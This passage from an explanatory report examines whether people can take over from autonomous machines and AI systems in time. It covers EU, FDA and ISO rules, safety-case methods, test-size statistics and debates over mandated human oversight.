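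Employers can also pay some of the cost. In England's National Health Service, patients normally claim against the hospital trust instead of the individual doctor. This protects the doctor's finances but not necessarily their reputation or career.

Detailed records would make it easier to assign blame fairly. Without the Uber car's data, investigators might have known that the driver failed to brake in time but not how late the alert came. The equivalent record for a doctor would include what the software displayed, what it left out and how long the doctor had to decide.

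## Tests and legal requirements before deployment

Most rules for construction machines, medical devices and rescue robots require a check that a person can take control, but not a check that the alert gives that person enough time to act. The Uber test car would have failed the second check, even though it had the steering wheel, brakes and safety driver needed to pass the first.

The main rules, guidance, and tests before deployment are the European Union's AI Act and Machinery Regulation, two FDA guidance documents, two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and a set of robot tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the tests, and ASTM International publishes them.

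| Rule or test | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Proof that a person can take over in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Means to monitor, override and stop the system | No set test |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Alerts and remote stopping for autonomous mobile machines | No |
| FDA guidance on automatic treatment | Final since September 2023, not binding | Fallback modes that allow for the user's reaction time | Yes, if the fallback needs a person |
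| FDA guidance on human factors | In use since 1 August 2026, not binding | User tests for some devices | Yes, if takeover is a critical task and the device needs user tests |
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Voluntary | Stop controls and measured stopping distances | No |
| ISO 17757:2019, earth-moving machines | Voluntary | Remote stopping, lost connections and access to the work area | No |
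| NIST and ASTM tests, rescue robots | Voluntary | Repeated tasks under remote control | No, because the operator is driving from the start |

### European law

The AI Act's current rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The supplier must make it possible for them to understand the system's limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

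The article sets no time limit for an overseer to respond, and no test of whether they can. A stop button that takes too long to reach might satisfy the rule on stopping, though a regulator could argue that this oversight is ineffective. The article is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

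Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this duty is hard to enforce and leaves out other causes of the bias, such as a system's design and the setting in which people use it. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study knew what a hidden score meant but still missed more treatments, so awareness may not be enough.

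Article 14 was due to apply to many systems in August 2026. The European Union postponed this through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

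A supplier that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting Article 14, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy and install a system in 2029 that nobody has assessed against the rule. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the supporting standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the Omnibus only provided more time. The delay could still be useful if the remaining standards define how to test oversight.

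EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, under the Omnibus, the AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until it does, an autonomous excavator sold in the EU from January 2027 has to meet only the regulation's existing supervision rules.

Those rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It distinguishes a driver, who moves a machine and may do so by remote control, from a supervisor, who monitors an autonomous machine without watching it all the time. Where a machine needs a supervisory function, these rules apply:

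- The machine must alert the supervisor to present or impending danger that requires intervention.
- The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing.
- The supervisor can only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the working area directly or indirectly.
- The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving it orders.
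- The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

The fourth rule probably protects people most, because it means safety should not depend on a quick response. The fifth is weaker than it looks, because the supervisory function is a device that can be active while the supervisor is doing something else.

A supervisor who uses a joystick to take over an excavator presumably becomes its driver, and different rules then apply. Those rules require a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically if the driver loses control or if a regular confirmation signal does not arrive within a specified time. Neither set of rules includes a test of the change from supervisor to driver, when the person is most likely to misjudge the situation.

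The regulation also covers the fault that killed the worker at the water-bottling warehouse. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stoppage only if this does not create a hazardous situation.

### American guidance

The FDA's 2023 guidance on automatic treatment comes closest to requiring proof of a timely takeover. It covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment in response. If a fallback mode needs a person, manufacturers should consider that person's reaction time and verify that users can respond and carry out the expected tasks. The device should not obstruct someone trying to take over.

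The guidance also specifies what the person needs to know. For example, if a sensor comes loose while a machine is adjusting a drug dose, the machine can continue at a preset rate, but it should report to the clinician why it changed mode, how much of the drug the patient has received, how the patient's vital signs have changed, and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, it should prompt the clinician to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Otherwise it might repeat a dose the patient has already had.

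Automatic treatment can also hide the need for a takeover. If a machine keeps blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, it may prevent the alarm that would have alerted staff that the patient was getting worse. The guidance therefore recommends showing how much treatment the machine is delivering, with alarms if necessary.

The guidance consists of recommendations and gives no specific advice on machine learning. It applies only to devices that control treatment, so it would not cover a system that sorts mammograms.

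The FDA's newer guidance on human factors covers medical devices more generally. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, explain that it sorts applications into three categories. Only the third calls for new tests with users. These are likely to be needed when a device has a complex interface or known problems with user error, and when users have critical tasks, meaning tasks that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Taking over from a failed ventilator would presumably be a critical task.

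In one of their examples, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects gut lesions, and no new user tests are needed because the screen, users and training are unchanged. That is sensible for software that only marks lesions, but similar reasoning could leave a gap in the testing of deferral systems. If a new algorithm defers twice as many scans, or harder ones, the doctor's job changes even if the screen stays the same.

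### Robot standards and rescue tests

ISO revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The standard covers emergency stops, protective stops and enabling devices. An enabling device is a switch that an operator must hold in a middle position for the robot to move. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes harder in a panic.

ISO 10218 requires manufacturers to measure how long a robot arm takes to stop and how far it travels before stopping. Designers then use a related standard to decide where to put a light beam that detects people, assuming that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If detection and stopping take half a second, the beam must be at least 80 centimetres from the danger, plus an allowance for reach. A rule on takeovers could use a similar calculation with the operator's response time, but ISO 10218 does not include such a rule.

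ISO 17757, a standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, covers positioning, obstacle detection, communication, remote stopping and control of access to the autonomous area. It requires a risk assessment, which could cover slow responses by supervisors, but it sets no general limit on takeover time.

In the NIST and ASTM tests for rescue robots, a robot climbs stairs, crosses ramps and uneven blocks, searches mazes and drives to the edge of radio range. The operator works from a station where they cannot see or hear the robot directly, and repeats each task, often 10 to 30 times. The results show what a particular robot and operator can do together, which helps rescue teams choose equipment.

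Tests in which the operator controls the robot throughout do not show whether the operator could take over from an autonomous one. The same courses could test this with little extra equipment. The robot would drive itself while the operator did another job, and would signal for help when the operator did not expect it.

### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "handovers do not expose anyone to unacceptable risk", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building a safety case.

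AMLAS (2021) covers components that use machine learning, such as the software that finds the façade robot's mark on the wall. The first two of its six stages are to define the component's role in safety and set its safety requirements. The other four are to gather evidence about the training data, the training process, tests of the finished model, and its behaviour once installed.

SACE (2022) covers the whole machine in its surroundings. The developer describes where the machine will work, identifies dangerous scenarios and decides how the machine will stay safe in each one. Later stages turn those decisions into requirements and check the design against them. One of the eight stages covers the machine leaving the conditions it was designed for, which is when it is most likely to need a person.

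The two methods complement each other. SACE might lead to a requirement that the drilling robot detect 95% of blocked views before the drill touches the wall. AMLAS would then provide the argument that the vision software meets this requirement.

One serious hazard with the drilling robot is that a crooked hole weakens a bracket, which later lets a façade panel fall on someone. The argument could run as follows, with existing evidence from Chen and colleagues' experiments.

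| Step | Claim | Existing evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Drilling with a blocked view can produce a dangerous hole | Automatic holes tilted by 11.2° with 75% of the view blocked | How much tilt makes a bracket unsafe |
| Trigger | The robot detects a blocked view before contact | It rejects targets that score too low | Share of blocked views it misses |
| Takeover | The operator corrects the aim or cancels the hole | Novices completed 73% of such holes | Results for skilled operators interrupted during other work |
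| Fallback | If nobody answers, the arm waits away from the wall | The emergency stop acts in about 120 milliseconds | Tests with unanswered requests |
| Inspection | Someone finds any bad hole before a panel goes up | None | Share of bad holes found |

This argument doesn't depend on a person taking over quickly. Before the drill touches the wall, the arm can wait for an hour without hurting anyone. Once the drill is in the wall, the robot's own limits on force and speed have to keep people safe, because a person would react too slowly. Designing the handover this way is usually easier than proving that an operator will react within two seconds.

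Putting numbers on the argument shows where more work would help. Suppose that 20% of views are blocked and the robot misses 5% of those. It drills a dangerous hole in 30% of the cases it misses, operators leave one in 5% of the cases they receive, and inspectors overlook 10% of dangerous holes. The number that remain in every 10,000 holes is

- from missed triggers: 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3
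- from operators' errors: 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 9.5

A perfect trigger would only reduce the total from 12.5 to 10, because operators would make mistakes on some of the extra cases they received. Halving the operators' error rate would reduce the total to about 8. The team should therefore improve the operators' training or display before improving the detector.

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. They may not, since dust that hides the mark from the robot could also hide a crooked hole from the inspector. A good safety case has to address such shared causes of failure.

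A poorly prepared safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft with a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers. An independent reviewer should therefore look for evidence against each claim, and the developer should state in advance what result would show that the claim is false.

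### What to measure

Before deployment, a developer should measure at least the following:

- Missed deferrals. Experts review a random sample of the cases the system kept, without seeing its answers.
- Unnecessary deferrals. The system records what it would have done with each case it passed on, so that reviewers can check whether it was right.
- Human error on deferred cases, among the people who will do the job and under their normal working conditions.
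- Takeover time, from the alert to stable control, compared with the time available.
- Unanswered requests, including those that reach someone only after the fallback has started.
- Workload at peak demand, such as a night shift with one supervisor and several machines in trouble.
- Harm per case or per hour, compared with both the machine alone and people alone. It should include harm from delay.

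An average takeover time can hide the slow takeovers, which matter most. If 100 test takeovers average six seconds but eight exceed the ten seconds available, the handover is too slow in 8% of tests.

Small failure rates also add up across the steps. Suppose the system detects 95% of dangerous situations, people notice 98% of its alerts, 92% of their responses are in time and 90% of those are correct. The handover then succeeds in

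0.95 × 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.90 = 77%

of dangerous situations, although no step succeeds less than 90% of the time. A developer who reported only the detection rate would give a much too favourable picture.

The last comparison, with the machine alone and people alone, is often the hardest to make. It may be unethical to let a machine treat patients unsupervised to measure how many it harms. Evaluators can estimate the machine-only result from replays and simulations. Records from before the system was introduced can help estimate the human-only result, though the patients or working conditions may have changed since then.

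### How many cases are enough

A test with no serious harm does not prove that the risk is zero. If the chance of harm in each case is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

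| Cases without serious harm | Upper 95% limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

This is a one-sided limit, so it is slightly lower than the top of a two-sided 95% interval. The first row uses the exact formula because the approximation is less accurate for small samples.

In its general guidance of 2016, the FDA recommended that human-factors tests include at least 15 people from each user group. Such tests are good at revealing a confusing display, but they cannot show that takeovers rarely fail. The second row matches Utah's threshold of 250 prescriptions, after which a group of drugs can leave the first phase. Even if none of those prescriptions caused serious harm, the true rate could still be 12 patients in every 1,000.

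If harm occurs in one case, a developer needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. If harm occurs in two, the developer needs about 6,300.

Only tasks in which the robot hands over control count as evidence about handovers. If a drilling robot asks for help with one hole in 20, it must drill about 60,000 holes to produce 3,000 requests. At 200 holes a day, that would take 300 working days.

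The cases must also be independent, which they rarely are. Suppose ten operators each handle 300 requests. If some operators are consistently better than others, 3,000 requests are worth far fewer than 3,000 separate ones. Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of requests per operator and ρ measures how alike one operator's results are. Even with a low ρ of 0.05, the 3,000 requests provide about as much information as 188 independent ones. The upper limit on the risk is then about 1.6% instead of 0.1%. Testing more operators would help much more than giving the same ten more work.

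A software update can also make old results less relevant. A developer that changes the trigger every month must repeat the test each time or show that the change could not have affected handovers.

### What simulation and staged release can add

Simulation can reduce the number of test cases needed by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose that these arise in 1% of cases, and that harm occurs only if a handover then fails. To keep the overall risk below 1 in 1,000, handovers must fail in fewer than 10% of dangerous situations. By the rule of three, about 30 simulated dangerous situations without a failure would support a failure rate below 10%. In ordinary use, it would take about 3,000 cases to encounter that many.

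This shortcut depends on knowing how often danger arises, and that data still has to come from real use. The simulated emergencies also have to resemble real ones, and the artificial noise in Lee and colleagues' test may not have. A simulation can test thousands of blocked views and lost connections, but it is much less useful for finding problems its designers did not think of.

People in a simulator usually know that something is about to go wrong, so they may react faster than they would during a normal shift. A company can reduce this problem by inserting occasional test alarms into normal shifts. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff check. Test alarms should not be so frequent that they distract people from real ones.

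Staged release can reveal problems that simulation misses. In the first stage, the system runs silently while people make every decision, and researchers compare its decisions with theirs. This puts almost nobody at extra risk but, like a replay, it cannot show how well people handle deferred cases. The system can then propose actions for approval, later act under close supervision, and finally act with occasional checks.

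The rule of three can help set the size of each stage. After 250 cases without serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, about 12 patients in a next stage of 1,000 could suffer serious harm. A stage of 100 patients would reduce this to about one, and the developer could then expand gradually. The developer should also decide before starting which results would halt the release, because bad results are easy to explain away once a product has customers.

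European law now permits more of this kind of testing. The European Union extended the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Member states can also permit such tests for AI in machinery if they set up a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission.

### Proof first or supervised release

One reason to require proof before release is that the people at risk may not have knowingly accepted it. A pedestrian beside a building site has not agreed to test an autonomous excavator, and a patient may not understand that a prescription service is an experiment. Early results can also be misleading because serious failures are rare. A system with a 1 in 500 risk of harming someone in each case has a 61% chance of completing 250 cases without harm, and by then a hospital may have reorganised its staff around it. The American College of Physicians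 wanted proof before the release of systems that renew prescriptions autonomously.

Supporters of supervised release can reply that some evidence, such as how hospital staff respond to alerts after two years, can come only from real use. Waiting also causes harm when experts are scarce, because without an imperfect system there may be no treatment or search at all.

Whether this argument works depends on who uses the system. Suppose 1,000 people need a prescription renewed. Of these, 600 can see a doctor, and errors harm 0.5% of them. The other 400 cannot, and going without their medicine harms 3% of them. In total, 15 people are harmed. Now suppose an AI service harms 2.5% of its users.

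| Who uses the AI service | People harmed |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 |
| Only the 400 without a doctor | 13 |
| The same 400, plus 300 who could have seen a doctor | 19 |

The same service reduces harm for people who have no access to an expert and increases it for people who do. A regulator that approves a system because experts are scarce should therefore direct it to the first group, or at least record how many users could have reached an expert instead.

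A shortage of experts also weakens the safeguard. A deferral policy requires experts to answer the system's requests, and supervised release requires more of them to check its work. A rural clinic with no doctor to review prescriptions may also have none to respond when the system defers. The proposal should state who will answer requests, during what hours, and how many they can handle.

The proof required before release should depend on what happens when a handover fails. Early supervised use is reasonable for a robot that maps empty corridors or waits away from a wall, because people can correct most of its failures later. Such use is much harder to justify for a machine that controls a patient's breathing, because a late takeover could be fatal within minutes.

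### Whether required oversight can make things worse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. He examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. Many relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, though research suggests people are bad at this. An agency could justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

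His argument applies well to rules that require only a control, such as a stop button. A company could comply by providing the button and a warning about automation bias, then present its system as safe because a person is in charge. The public might then accept a machine it would otherwise have rejected.

Green's examples, however, may be unusually difficult for overseers, because a judge who sees a score for the risk of reoffending may never learn whether it was right. By contrast, an operator can often see that a camera is blocked, and a radiologist eventually learns which patients had cancer. The PRAIM radiologists found cancers after safety-net alerts, so people and machines can sometimes correct each other.

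Other researchers accept much of his criticism but think better design could make oversight work. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed that effective overseers need the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and suitable intentions. The Uber driver had the power to brake but was looking at her phone. Johann Laux argues that institutions should expect some overseers to be incompetent or badly motivated, and check their work accordingly.

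Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow it. He does not propose simply removing the people. His approach would shift the burden of proof to the organisation that wants to use the system. For a handover, the evidence would have to include how often people respond in time and how often they are right, two measurements that Article 14 does not currently specify.
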